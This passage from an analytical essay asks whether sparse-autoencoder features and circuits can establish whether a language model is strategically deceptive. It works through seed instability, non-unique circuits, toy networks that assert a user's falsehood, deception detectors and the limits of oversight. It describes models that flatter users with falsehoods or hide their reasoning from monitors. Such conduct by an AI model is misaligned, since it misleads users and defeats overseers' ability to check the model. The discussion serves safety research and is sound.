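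For safety, the error doesn't have to be zero as long as it never turns an honest answer into a deceptive one. Researchers would have to show that this holds for every input, and they can't assume it does if 39% of the influence runs through the error.

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network partly as being able to predict its behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs", which is a demanding standard. They also ask how best to carve a network "at its joints". A complete description of a network might be only one of many, each dividing the network differently.

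### Different seeds and different features

If there were one true set of features and autoencoders found it, the random seed used to start their training would make no difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training pairs of autoencoders on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a counterpart in the other. Each feature has one direction that detects it and another that rebuilds it, and they counted a feature as shared if both directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its counterpart, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

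Autoencoders from separate training runs shared only 42% of their features on Pythia 160M, a small research model, with 32,768 features each, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, with 131,000 each. Even when Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had good descriptions, so a single run probably misses features that people could understand. Overlap fell as the number of features grew and rose with longer training, and it was higher for an older type of autoencoder.

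In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues studied the same problem with 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, trained on one layer of GPT-2. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

The unstable features had little effect on average. Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing some stable features with removing four times as many unstable ones, because the unstable ones are active less often. Removing the stable features did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial things like fragments of words, and the word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, against 11% for stable features.

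The unstable features differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues think that autoencoders with different seeds represent the same information with different features. Similarly, screens mix colours from red, green and blue, while printers mix much the same range from cyan, magenta and yellow. If this interpretation is right, the instability is a failure at level 3, but the information remains accessible.

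This is reassuring about typical text but less so about rare behaviour. A feature that mattered in only one conversation in a million would barely affect the average prediction, so it would look unimportant in this test even if it controlled whether the model told the truth in that conversation.

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask (2025) asked whether autoencoders find a set of units that is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that the units don't break down into smaller ones. To test completeness, Leask moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some only replaced existing features, but others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Adding all of the new features reduced the reconstruction error by about 10%.

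Leask tested whether features are atomic by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. Its 2,304 components explained about 55% of the variance among 49,152 directions, with around four components used for each, so many features in the large dictionary look like combinations. Shi and colleagues note that this doesn't show which units the network uses, because the test broke down the directions without checking what happens when someone intervenes on the pieces. The random seed mattered much less for small dictionaries. In one with 3,072 features, 94% had a match in a second run.

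### One small network with 45,702 explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether a circuit explanation, which covers the connections as well as the parts, leaves only one candidate. They used networks small enough to go through the possible explanations one by one.

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. XOR can be computed from simpler steps in different ways. One way is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. To explain the network, one must identify which steps it takes and where it takes them.

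Méloux and colleagues first looked for the parts of a network that compute XOR, and then for the steps those parts carry out. They listed every sub-network, ran each with the rest of the network removed, and kept the 85 that still computed XOR without error. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate like AND or OR, working forward from the inputs. A label passed if the neuron's activity separated the cases in which that gate gives 1 from those in which it gives 0. If several labels passed, they followed up each one. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations altogether, an average of 535.8 each.

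They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that could carry out their steps. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the neurons, and checked that both gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches that could not be extended, including some for each algorithm. Together with the others, this makes 45,702 explanations of one tiny network, most of them incompatible with one another.

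Other networks gave similar results. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though only up to about four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. These layers were still very small, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently.

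The circuits pass a version of level 4, because each can stand in for the whole network, and the matched algorithms also pass a causal test like those at level 5. But these results don't single out an account that is faithful at level 6. The circuit test was also lenient, because it ignored what the rest of the network was doing. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard that requires an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states or justify leaving some out. That would rule out many of the 85 circuits, but it wouldn't decide between two dictionaries that both rebuild all of those states.

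### Circuits in language models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can vary how they look for one. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, did this for GPT-2 small on a standard task, completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale combined published options for seven choices analysts must make, such as how to switch off a component and how to measure the effect, giving 15,840 ways of doing the analysis. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into the kind of simple claim a company might file with a regulator, stating which layers are responsible and how widely the work is spread.

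Pairs of analyses reached different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, made by 41% of analyses, was that the computation happens in the early layers and is widely spread. The next most common, at 28%, was that a few components in the late layers perform it. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, and a test of what the circuits do found hardly more agreement than chance. Differences in circuit size explained some of the disagreement, but 27% of pairs still disagreed when Mahale held size fixed and left it out of the claim. The circuits were still more consistent than random ones of the same size, so the methods do find something.

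Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) reached a more encouraging result in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence like A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to predict D. They varied how common the words were and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. Connections found for one group of words also helped with the others, even though the circuits for common and rare words looked different enough to suggest separate mechanisms. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits was enough to recover at least 99% of their performance.

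Makou and colleagues also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small models to use two different rules depending on a cue, and used the method to find that the circuits differed in function as well as structure. They conclude that a circuit search returns one of many equivalent circuits. However, they only compared connections between whole components, not features inside a component.

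These two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Makou and colleagues used one search method and changed the words, while Mahale changed the method. More than half of Mahale's circuits came from a single measure of success that almost every analysis passed, so some of them may reproduce the behaviour too poorly to count as serious alternatives. Good circuits for simple tasks probably overlap in function. But an analyst who has found only one circuit can't tell whether a given connection belongs to the common core or is a by-product of the search.

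Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied single neurons in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the values they have when the model answers only the first step. The model then usually preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". Changing 12 randomly chosen neurons never had this effect.

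A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. Often a few neurons were enough to change the model's preferred answer. Among the questions where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it on 3 of 10 for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. So a successful intervention shows that a group of neurons can control the answer, but not that it is the only group that can.

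Yavuz also found that an intervention can have a large effect without showing what the neurons represent. In a simpler task about capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. But giving them the values they had on other questions changed almost nothing, because those values were nearly the same on every question. The neurons affected the answer, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city. For the same reason, if switching off a supposed deception feature makes a model more honest, this does not show that the feature represents deception.

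### Whether a property needs a single base

All of this is compatible with supervenience, because a property can have more than one base. For example, a temperature in Celsius fixes whether water freezes, and so does the same temperature in Fahrenheit. Suppose that two dictionaries both rebuild every activation h exactly, so that h = g(a) = k(b), where a and b are the feature strengths in the two dictionaries and g and k are the rules for rebuilding. Any property that depends only on h is then fixed by a alone and also by b alone, even if the dictionaries have no features in common. The 45,702 explanations are also compatible with supervenience, since they all describe one network whose weights fix everything it computes.

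This argument requires each dictionary to be complete, and no existing one is. If two dictionaries leave out different things, one may contain what matters for deception while the other doesn't. For example, one training run might produce a clear feature for hiding a result from the user, while a run with another seed might spread the same information over several features with harmless names, or leave it in the reconstruction error. An inspector would then flag the model using the first dictionary but clear the same model using the second. If there is a fact of the matter, at least one of those verdicts must be wrong.

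Non-uniqueness also affects what it means for two networks to have "the same features". Two dictionaries extracted from a single network may share only 30% of their entries, so by this test a network might not have the same features as itself. A supervenience claim about the dictionary therefore has to specify how to extract it, including the size and the seed. The claim could instead rest on whatever stays the same across runs, like the regions of activation space that Gerasimov and colleagues found. But regions don't have names as features do, and the reason for using features was that people could read them.

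Combining several runs helps only partly. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from different runs and built new dictionaries from the most reproducible ones, with little or no loss in variance explained. This is a sensible way to describe ordinary text, but it could be the wrong choice for safety. Unstable features are active less often on average, so this method might discard a feature for some unusual kind of deception. Keeping every feature from every run avoids this, but the list keeps growing. After nine runs, Paulo and Belrose were still finding many features that no other run had.

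Another option is to report a verdict only if most analyses agree on it. Mahale proposes such a rule for circuits: a claim is fit to file if a required share of reasonable analyses supports it. The most lenient version requires 80%, and the most common claim about GPT-2 reached 41%. Even unanimous agreement would not prove that no features are missing, since autoencoders trained on the same text could all miss the same rare one.

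## Can two networks share their features and differ in deception?

Researchers disagree about how to extract features, but suppose they settled on one method. They could then ask whether any two networks with the same features must also be alike in deception. If the question covers all possible networks, one pair that shares its features but differs in deception is enough to show that they need not be.

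Philosophers often argue this way. If one kind of property reduces to another, the first must supervene on the second, so a critic can attack the reduction by denying the supervenience, even before anyone has worked out the details. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the theory of knowledge. On a simple causal theory, a person knows by sight that something is a barn if the barn caused the belief in the right way. Alvin Goldman imagined someone looking at a real barn in a district full of barn façades. The barn causes the belief as it would anywhere else, but the person seems not to know that it is a barn, since a façade would have produced the same belief. If that is correct, the theory fails whatever "the right way" means. Likewise, a critic can challenge the claim that features fix deception before anyone has said which combination of features amounts to deception.

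### A network with three numbers inside

A hypothetical network has three numbers, (a, b, r), in its last hidden layer. The dictionary labels a as "the user is mistaken" and b as "correcting the user reduces approval", but has no entry for r. The network multiplies each number by a read-out weight and adds the results to get a score. If the score is above zero, the network outputs a statement that the user's mistaken claim is right. Otherwise, it outputs a correction.

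| Network | Activity (a, b, r) | Read-out weights | Score | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | (−1, 0.5, 0) | −0.5 | Corrects the user |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0) | (−1, 2, 0) | 1 | Asserts the falsehood |
| 3 | (1, 1, 0) | (−1, 0.5, 1) | −0.5 | Corrects the user |
| 4 | (1, 1, 1) | (−1, 0.5, 1) | 0.5 | Asserts the falsehood |

Let networks 1 and 2 have identical lower layers, so that a, b and r are the same in both on every input, and let them differ only in the weight on b. When the user is mistaken (a = 1) and b lies between 0 and 1, network 1 never scores above −0.5, so it always corrects the user. Network 2 asserts the falsehood whenever b exceeds 0.5. The networks have the same dictionary and the same feature strengths on every input, but different standing tendencies, so neither the dictionary nor the activity base fixes what a network asserts. The example leaves open whether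 the circuit base does, because that base includes the connection from b to the output.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which describes the features Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, says that the mere existence of features for deception and power-seeking should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, and that a satisfactory analysis would probably have to cover their circuits.

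Real networks have many layers, and a different weight in one layer usually changes the activity in later ones. A dictionary covering every layer would therefore separate many pairs of networks that look alike in a single layer, which is a good reason to extract features from more than one. But there is always a last step from the features to the output, and two networks can still differ there. A dictionary could cover this step only by counting the output itself as a feature, which would make it true by definition that networks with the same features produce the same output.

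Networks 3 and 4 have the same read-out weights and the same strengths for a and b, but they differ in r because their lower layers compute it differently. The unnamed part, r, determines what the network asserts, so even the circuit base does not fix the assertion if the dictionary omits something like r. Within a single network, if r is 0 on one input and 1 on another while a and b stay the same, the named features do not fix what the network does even at the narrowest scope.

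The unnamed part, r, can be very small and still change the sign of the score. If its weight were 60, an r of 0.01 would add 0.6 and raise the score from −0.5 to 0.1.

Two networks that agree in a, b, r and every weight get the same score, so no matched pair is possible on that base.

### From a falsehood to deception

Deception takes more than asserting a falsehood, and nothing in (a, b, r) represents what the user will come to believe. Network 2 may just have a habit of agreeing with people when disagreement is unwelcome. Someone who thinks features fix whether a network is deceptive could therefore accept that the pairs show features don't fix conduct, but deny that they show the same about deception.

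This defence is weak. Suppose that deception also requires a feature for "the user will believe this answer" and another for the outcome that the belief would serve. Two networks can both have these features, with the same strengths on every input, even if the features push the answer towards the falsehood in one network and have no influence on it in the other. The second network represents everything a liar needs to, but it doesn't lie. The defender might reply that *trying* to deceive consists in this influence. That is plausible, but it concedes that the connections belong in the base.

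The same argument applies to the unnamed part, since r could control whether the two features influence the answer. If deception depends on what a network does with its representations, a list of those representations and their strengths won't determine whether the network is deceptive.

### What a feature's strongest examples leave open

The networks above share features in a strict sense, because each feature has the same strength on every input. Researchers usually know much less about a feature. For image networks, a common technique is feature visualization, which searches for an artificial image that activates a unit as strongly as possible. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examines what we can learn about the unit from such an image, and proves its theorems by constructing matched pairs.

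They treat a unit as a function f from inputs to activations between 0 and 1. The visualization shows where f is lowest and highest, and its value at each point. A user then tries to predict f on other inputs by any method. If she always guesses halfway between the lowest and highest values, her error is never more than half the range. Their first theorem shows that no method can guarantee a smaller error. For any method and any unit f, there is another unit f′ with the same visualization on which the method is wrong by at least half the range for some input.

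The proof uses simple functions. Suppose the input is a single number x from 0 to 1, which measures how misleading a text is. One unit stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs steadily to 1. Another climbs from 0 to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. Both are at their lowest at x = 0 and their highest at x = 1, but at x = 0.5 the first is at 0 and the second is at 1. If a user guesses that the activation at x = 0.5 is 0.5, the guess is off by 0.5 for both units, and any other guess is further off for one of them. By the second theorem, the user can't even reliably tell whether the activation is nearer the top or the bottom of its range.

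Knowing that the unit belongs to a neural network, or that its activation never falls as x rises, doesn't help, because both units in the example meet these conditions. The result also covers networks "trained" to minimise error, but only in the sense that the unit would be the best possible fit to some body of data, which a real training run might not find. Knowing that the unit is convex (its graph never bends downwards) could at best reduce the guaranteed error from half the range to a quarter. A known limit on how fast the activation can change helps only if the limit is tight. The positive results concern very simple units. If the unit is constant, or a straight-line function of a single number, the visualization is enough to recover it exactly. With two or more numbers as input, the visualization may not be enough to recover even a linear unit.

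These theorems don't imply that predictions from visualizations are usually wrong. Geirhos and colleagues discuss an experiment by Borowski and colleagues in which people did better than chance at using a unit's visualizations to pick which of two photographs activated it strongly, though one photograph always produced an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one. A person's way of reading visualizations may work for some units, but Geirhos and colleagues know of no way to tell in advance which ones.

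They also checked an ordinary, unmodified image classifier. If a visualization for "cat" shows what the network responds to in cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. Through the first two thirds of the network, its activations were only about as similar to those from cat photographs as the activations from photographs of other things were. The similarity increased only in the later layers.

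The argument also applies to natural examples, since two functions can share their five or ten strongest inputs and differ widely on similar inputs. This matters for language models, where labels usually come from the texts that activate a feature most strongly. Two networks might each have a feature whose top texts all involve concealment, and both features would get the label "concealment" even if only one is active during mild evasions. Shared labels are therefore even weaker evidence of a match than shared activity, and an inspector who relies on them may think two networks match when they don't.

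### The same behaviour for different reasons

With a matched pair, researchers hold the features constant and look for a difference in behaviour. Safety researchers often have the opposite problem, where two models behave alike on every input anyone can check, but for different reasons. Suppose one classifier sorts statements by whether they are true, and another by whether an intelligent person would believe them. They agree on "Paris is the capital of France" and on everything else people can judge reliably, but they may disagree on harder questions. Researchers have to work out which classifier is which from their internal activity, without any labelled examples on which they disagree.

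Marks and colleagues tried a simple version with Pythia 70M, a very small language model. They trained a classifier on short biographies of male professors and female nurses, so profession and gender always went together. A classifier could do equally well on these biographies by learning either one. When they tested it on a balanced set that included female professors and male nurses, its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time and profession only 62%.

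They then showed that the balanced set wasn't needed to discover this. They found the 67 dictionary features that contributed most to the classifier's answers on the original biographies, and judged that 55 of them concerned gender, based on the texts and words associated with each feature. Switching these off raised the accuracy for profession to 89%. Retraining the final step afterwards raised it to 93%, as good as training on balanced data from the start.

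This result supports the view that features fix such properties, because the features showed what the classifier was tracking and the available behaviour did not. The case was easy, though, because anyone can tell a feature for female names from one for nursing. A feature for "true" and a feature for "what intelligent people believe" would be active on the same easy statements and would probably get the same label, and comparing the features would then be as hard as comparing the behaviour.

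Two networks may also appear to match only because the tests missed a difference. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Similarly, two networks whose features seem identical in every test may differ on an input nobody has tried. They would then not be a matched pair, so they could not refute the claim that features fix whether a network is deceptive.

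How much would complete agreement in behaviour reveal about the inside of a network? Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study a family of models that includes ordinary language models. The last hidden layer turns an input x into a list of numbers f(x), each possible output y has a list of read-out weights g(y), and the probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Suppose that two such models, with last layers of the same size, give every output the same probability on every input. If their activity and read-out weights make use of every dimension, then

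f(x) = A f′(x)

for some invertible matrix A, and the read-out weights differ by a corresponding change. In other words, one model's last layer is a stretched or rotated version of the other's, and a concept that a linear probe can read in one is also readable in the other. The theorem covers only the last layer, so the two models could still arrive there in quite different ways.

Near agreement between two models' probabilities guarantees much less than exact agreement. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence, a standard measure of the average difference between those probabilities, can be arbitrarily small while no matrix comes close to relating the models' last layers. They also found large differences between image classifiers that performed about equally well.

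In a follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, show that a different measure does better. If the models' raw scores are close on average, their last layers must be similar. Close probabilities guarantee close scores only under a further assumption, that every output has a probability of at least some τ. Then

(distance between scores)² ≤ (4(log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

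A model with 50,000 possible tokens can't give all of them a probability above 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million, which makes the guarantee useless in practice. Developers often train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" by minimising KL divergence. Nielsen and colleagues found that such a student can match its teacher's predictions but lose concepts that a linear probe could read in the teacher.

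### A thin base or a full one

One reply to the toy pairs is that their base leaves too much out. Adding the read-out weights to the base separates networks 1 and 2, and adding r separates networks 3 and 4. Expanding the base this way stays within mechanistic interpretability, which Barez and colleagues define as the study of a model's activations and of the parameters that produce them. That definition covers more than a list of features.

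However, r is a feature only if someone can name it. Once the base includes unnamed activity and every weight, the claim is again just that identical networks do the same thing, which is uncontroversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any set of properties supervenes on itself, and the claim is true for the same reason. It would be true even if nobody could interpret the activity or the weights.

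Anyone defending the claim therefore faces a dilemma. A small set of named features is readable, but two networks can share those features and still differ in deception, which refutes the claim. Ruling out such pairs requires expanding the set to include everything in which two networks could differ.

Researchers could try to find a base in between by naming more of the network. If r turned out to stand for "the user can't check this answer", they would add it to the dictionary, and networks 3 and 4 would no longer match. But another pair of networks could still differ in something the larger dictionary leaves out.

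A better approach would be to show that the unnamed part is too weak to matter. In networks 3 and 4, the named features contribute −0.5 to the score, so r can't change the answer unless it contributes more than 0.5. If r were proven to contribute less than that, a and b would fix the answer on this input, even though they don't describe the whole network. But on another input the named features might contribute only −0.01, and then an unnamed contribution of 0.02 would produce the falsehood. This approach can work only for a network whose named features keep the score far from the threshold on every input that matters.

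### Only networks that training produces

The defender could instead keep the thin base and restrict the claim to networks that ordinary training produces. Nobody trained networks 1 to 4, and perhaps no ordinary training run would produce two networks with the same features and different uses for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the "cannot" in a supervenience claim comes in different strengths. For example, two metals can't differ in electrical conductivity without differing in thermal conductivity, but that is a law of nature, not of logic. The restricted claim about features would be weaker still. It would describe a regularity in what training produces, since the laws of nature don't stop anyone from setting a network's weights by hand.

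We have some reason to hope for such a regularity. Training adjusts a network's features and their connections together, so features that respond to the same things may also acquire the same uses. Nielsen and colleagues found in experiments on synthetic data that wider networks learned more similar representations, which suggests that larger models might vary less. But these experiments compared representations and did not examine deception. On the other hand, networks 1 and 2 differ in a single weight, and a little extra training that rewards approval might change it.

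Geirhos and colleagues note that the functions in their own pairs of networks are simple enough for ordinary training to learn, but how often it would learn them may depend on the data. They leave this as an open problem because answering it seems to require a detailed understanding of which networks training tends to produce.

The restricted claim also needs a definition of "ordinary" fixed in advance. Developers fine-tune models, reward them for many different behaviors and train them to imitate other models, and outsiders may plant material in the training data. If the defender calls a training run abnormal whenever it produces a counterexample, no evidence can refute the claim. The defender therefore has to specify which architectures, data and training methods the claim covers.

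Even then, the claim might be trivially true, because two separately trained networks will hardly ever have exactly the same features with exactly the same strengths, so there may be no matched pairs to test. Developers need to know whether networks with *similar* features are similar in deception. The encyclopedia treats this as a separate relation that supervenience does not imply, because a small difference in the base can make a large difference to the property. In the toy network, with a and b at 1 and r at 0, a weight of 0.99 on b gives a score of −0.01, and the network corrects the user. Raising the weight to 1.01 gives a score of 0.01, and the network asserts the falsehood.

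Researchers could test whether trained networks behave like this by training many networks under stated conditions, extracting features from all of them by one method, and checking whether the networks with the most similar features are also the most alike in deception. They could also compare a model before and after fine-tuning, which is the closest thing to a matched pair that developers routinely produce. A positive result would apply only to the training methods tested, so researchers would have to repeat the work when a developer adopted a new one.

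## Could someone who knew all the features work out whether a model deceives?

Features might fix whether a model deceives without giving a safety team any usable way to find out. Similarly, the product of two prime numbers fixes what the primes were, because no other pair of primes gives the same result. Anyone can recover them in principle by trying one divisor after another. But if each prime has several hundred digits, nobody can finish the search, and widely used forms of encryption depend on this.

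Three claims are easily confused. Supervenience is the claim that networks with the same features never differ in whether they deceive. Constructability is the claim that an ideal reasoner who knew all of a network's features and connections could work out whether it deceives, with unlimited time but no further observations. Feasibility is the claim that actual researchers could do this before the model is released. Feasibility implies constructability, and constructability implies supervenience, because if two networks with the same features could differ in whether they deceive, no one could tell them apart by reasoning from their features.

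The implications don't hold in the other direction. The prime numbers are an example of constructability without feasibility. The usual example of supervenience without constructability comes from ethics. The philosopher G. E. Moore held that two things exactly alike in their natural properties must be equally good, but that no description of natural properties logically implies that anything is good. So even if researchers had a complete account of a network's features and connections, it would still be an open question what they could conclude from it.

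### Rebuilding the whole from the parts

The physicist Philip Anderson, in *More Is Different* (1972), accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that knowing those laws is enough to reconstruct the world. His examples concern symmetry. The laws that govern molecules treat left and right alike, and an ammonia molecule flips so quickly between its two mirror-image arrangements that it shows the same symmetry. A sugar molecule is too large to flip in any reasonable time, so it stays left-handed or right-handed. Handedness becomes a property worth naming in sugar, even though the forces are the same as in ammonia, and someone who had studied only small molecules would have had little reason to look for it.

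Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise the same worry about interpretability. If features are like particles, questions about a model's goals may be more like questions in biology, and it may be hard or even impossible to answer them from the features. They think this limit can be overcome. Anderson's examples support their caution about what is feasible in practice, but don't show that an ideal reasoner would fail.

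David Chalmers and Frank Jackson defend something close to constructability in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (2001). Their base has four parts: all the microphysical truths (P), all the truths about conscious experience (Q), a statement that there is nothing further (T), and information about where and when the reasoner is (I). They argue that for any ordinary truth M, such as "there is water in the lake", a sufficiently good reasoner could know without further observation that

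if P and Q and T and I, then M.

From P, the reasoner could work out that a clear liquid fills the lakes and falls as rain. Anyone with the concept of water could then tell that this liquid is water, even if they couldn't define the word. By analogy, someone who understands what deceiving is could tell, given every detail of a model's processing, whether it deceived its user. T plays the same role as the "no further features" statement that a feature dictionary needs but cannot supply. But a dictionary describes only the inside of one network, not the whole world as P does.

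Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker had argued in 1999 that such derivations rely on more than concepts. They said that scientists identify water with H₂O partly because this gives the simplest overall theory, and that this judgement isn't part of the concept of water. Chalmers and Jackson reply that a concept can guide judgements about cases without any explicit analysis. This reply is less convincing for deception than for water. Two people could agree on every feature of a model that habitually leaves out bad news and still disagree about whether it is *trying* to mislead anyone. If so, the reasoner couldn't get an answer from the features, however well she reasoned.

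### From mechanism to intention

An algorithmic description of a network covers its features and how they interact, while an intentional description covers what the network believes, wants or is trying to do. "Strategic deception" belongs to the intentional description, so deriving it from features requires a way to get from the algorithmic description to the intentional one. How hard that is depends on how the two descriptions are related.

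The simplest possibility is that each intentional state corresponds to one internal variable. Refusal is the standard example. Some chat models have a single direction in activation space that reliably triggers a refusal, so "the model has decided to refuse" can be replaced by a measurement of the activation along that direction. Much work with sparse autoencoders seems to assume that other intentional states follow the same pattern.

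An intentional state might instead be composed of simpler states, each corresponding to its own direction. One direction might represent what the user believes and another what the model takes to be true. Deceiving would then be a certain relation between the two states, with no direction of its own, and a researcher would have to know that relation as well as the directions.

A network could represent the same fact in three slightly different ways, depending on how someone phrases the question. A researcher who found only one of these representations would get the right reading for some phrasings and no reading for others.

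The hardest case is tacit representation, where nothing inside the system represents a regularity in what it does. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) illustrates this with a chess program that searches a tree of possible moves. The program follows each move it could make through the opponent's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on, then scores the final positions and picks the move with the best result against good play. It may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside and opens a line of attack for the piece behind it. An opponent could notice the habit and prepare for it. But the program need not contain anything that represents discovered attacks, because the search can arrive at each one separately by finding that the move wins material.

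Looking for the "discovered attack feature" in this program would be like a mistake the philosopher Gilbert Ryle described. A visitor to Oxford sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is, not realising that the university is the way these are organised.

A property that is only tacitly represented can still be constructable, though. Someone with the program's code could discover the habit by running the search on thousands of positions and checking how many of the chosen moves fit the definition of a discovered attack, but they would need to already have that concept and be willing to do the calculation. Smith and colleagues don't find this exact mechanism very plausible for language models, though they suggest that something similar might occur in a model that reasons at length in activations instead of words.

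### A model with nothing inside

Smith and colleagues also describe a more extreme case, a model that is only an enormous table of stored responses. They adapt it from Ned Block's imaginary "Blockhead", which holds a conversation by looking up a prepared reply to everything anyone could say. The model converts each input into a hash, a scrambled code that gives the response's location in the table. Some responses might look like strategic deception to an outsider.

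Suppose a researcher labels a thousand of these responses as honest or deceptive and trains a probe on the hashes. The probe will do no better than chance on the next response, because a hash doesn't indicate whether the stored text is true. A person who knows the right answer to the question will catch the lie without using the model's internals.

If a model were a lookup table listing its output for every possible input, anyone could read the table to find out everything the model would say. Examining its internals would reveal nothing more than examining its behaviour, because the two would be the same. Nobody could build a complete table, since storing every possible output of even GPT-3, a model from 2020, would take far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. But a real network could still work like a table in places, with memorised responses to certain prompts and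 general mechanisms for the rest. A probe trained on some deceptions can detect others only if they share a mechanism, and Smith and colleagues regard whether they do as an open empirical question.

### Breaking deception into parts

If strategic deception is composed of simpler states, researchers can study those first. A plausible list has five entries:

- a model of the world, which lets the system predict what will follow from its actions;
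- a model of itself, including whether it is in training, under test or in use;
- a model of the user, including what the user believes and would come to believe;
- the ability to pursue a goal over a long period;
- the ability to keep its reasoning from an overseer who reads what it writes.

The world model needn't be accurate, since a model can base a plan on a false prediction. A model needs hidden reasoning to deceive only when someone is monitoring its written reasoning. It can also have hidden reasoning without deceiving anyone, and a long memory without scheming.

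Capable language models already have most of these abilities to some degree, and they need them for honest work. The toy networks had the same features but behaved differently because those features interacted differently. Likewise, whether a model deceives depends on how these abilities interact.

One test for strategic deception is whether the model would say something different if its beliefs about the listener changed. A model trained to say that the sky is green isn't being strategic, because it will say so whoever is listening. A strategic deceiver would change its statement if it came to think that the listener already knew the truth. If the network represents the listener's beliefs, someone who knew its full circuits could trace whether that representation influences the choice of statement, and in which direction. They would then have derived a large part of the property of strategic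 deception from the circuits.

Some researchers reply that progress doesn't require a general theory of how intentions relate to mechanisms. They can already match refusal to a mechanism well enough for the match to be useful, and other matches may follow. Even if no compact description captures an intention, it would be useful to learn that the intention depends on only one half of the network. A detector for statements that a model represents as false would catch many lies, even without a general account of deception.

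That is a fair defence of the research, but it supports a narrower conclusion than constructability. A detector for statements a model knows are false would miss a model that tells people what they want to hear without registering whether it is true. There is also no particular reason to expect simple correspondences for the intentions that matter most for safety. Smith and colleagues point to one partial correspondence that was available in 2025, when models could hardly carry out a complicated deception without writing out the plan in their reasoning. Reading that reasoning doesn't require looking at features, and the researchers expect that more capable models may stop writing out their plans.

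### Rice's theorem

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and decide whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. This result seems to rule out any general deception detector.

Suppose a detector could decide, for any program, whether it ever prints a lie. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P without showing its output and then, if P finishes, prints "Paris is in Spain". The new program prints a lie exactly when P finishes, so the detector could decide whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

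A language model performs a fixed number of steps for each token and reads at most a fixed number of tokens, so it always finishes and has a finite list of possible inputs. Someone could check every input in principle, but the list is too long to check in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ inputs of just ten tokens, and current models accept many thousands of tokens. The theorem is more relevant to a model that can write to an outside memory and reread it without limit, because the whole system is then closer to a general program.

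Rice's theorem also concerns a single method that works for every program. Someone may still be able to prove that a particular program never does a particular thing, and engineers regularly do this for software they have designed with the proof in mind. The theorem applies to properties of a program's output, so it doesn't directly cover deception if deception depends partly on how a model arrives at its output.

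### Is there anything quicker than running the model?

*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay on an AI safety forum, argues that knowing a model's internals will rarely allow anyone to predict its behaviour efficiently. It relies on computational irreducibility, the idea that there is no shortcut for predicting what some systems will do. An astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every day in between. Ecologists often cannot do the same for a forest, because its future depends on a long series of local interactions that no simpler model reproduces. According to the essay, advanced AI systems acting in complicated environments will probably be like the forest, so the most efficient way to find out what such a system will do would be to run it in exactly that environment. Coarse models could still give reliable predictions, but only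 about a limited range of things.

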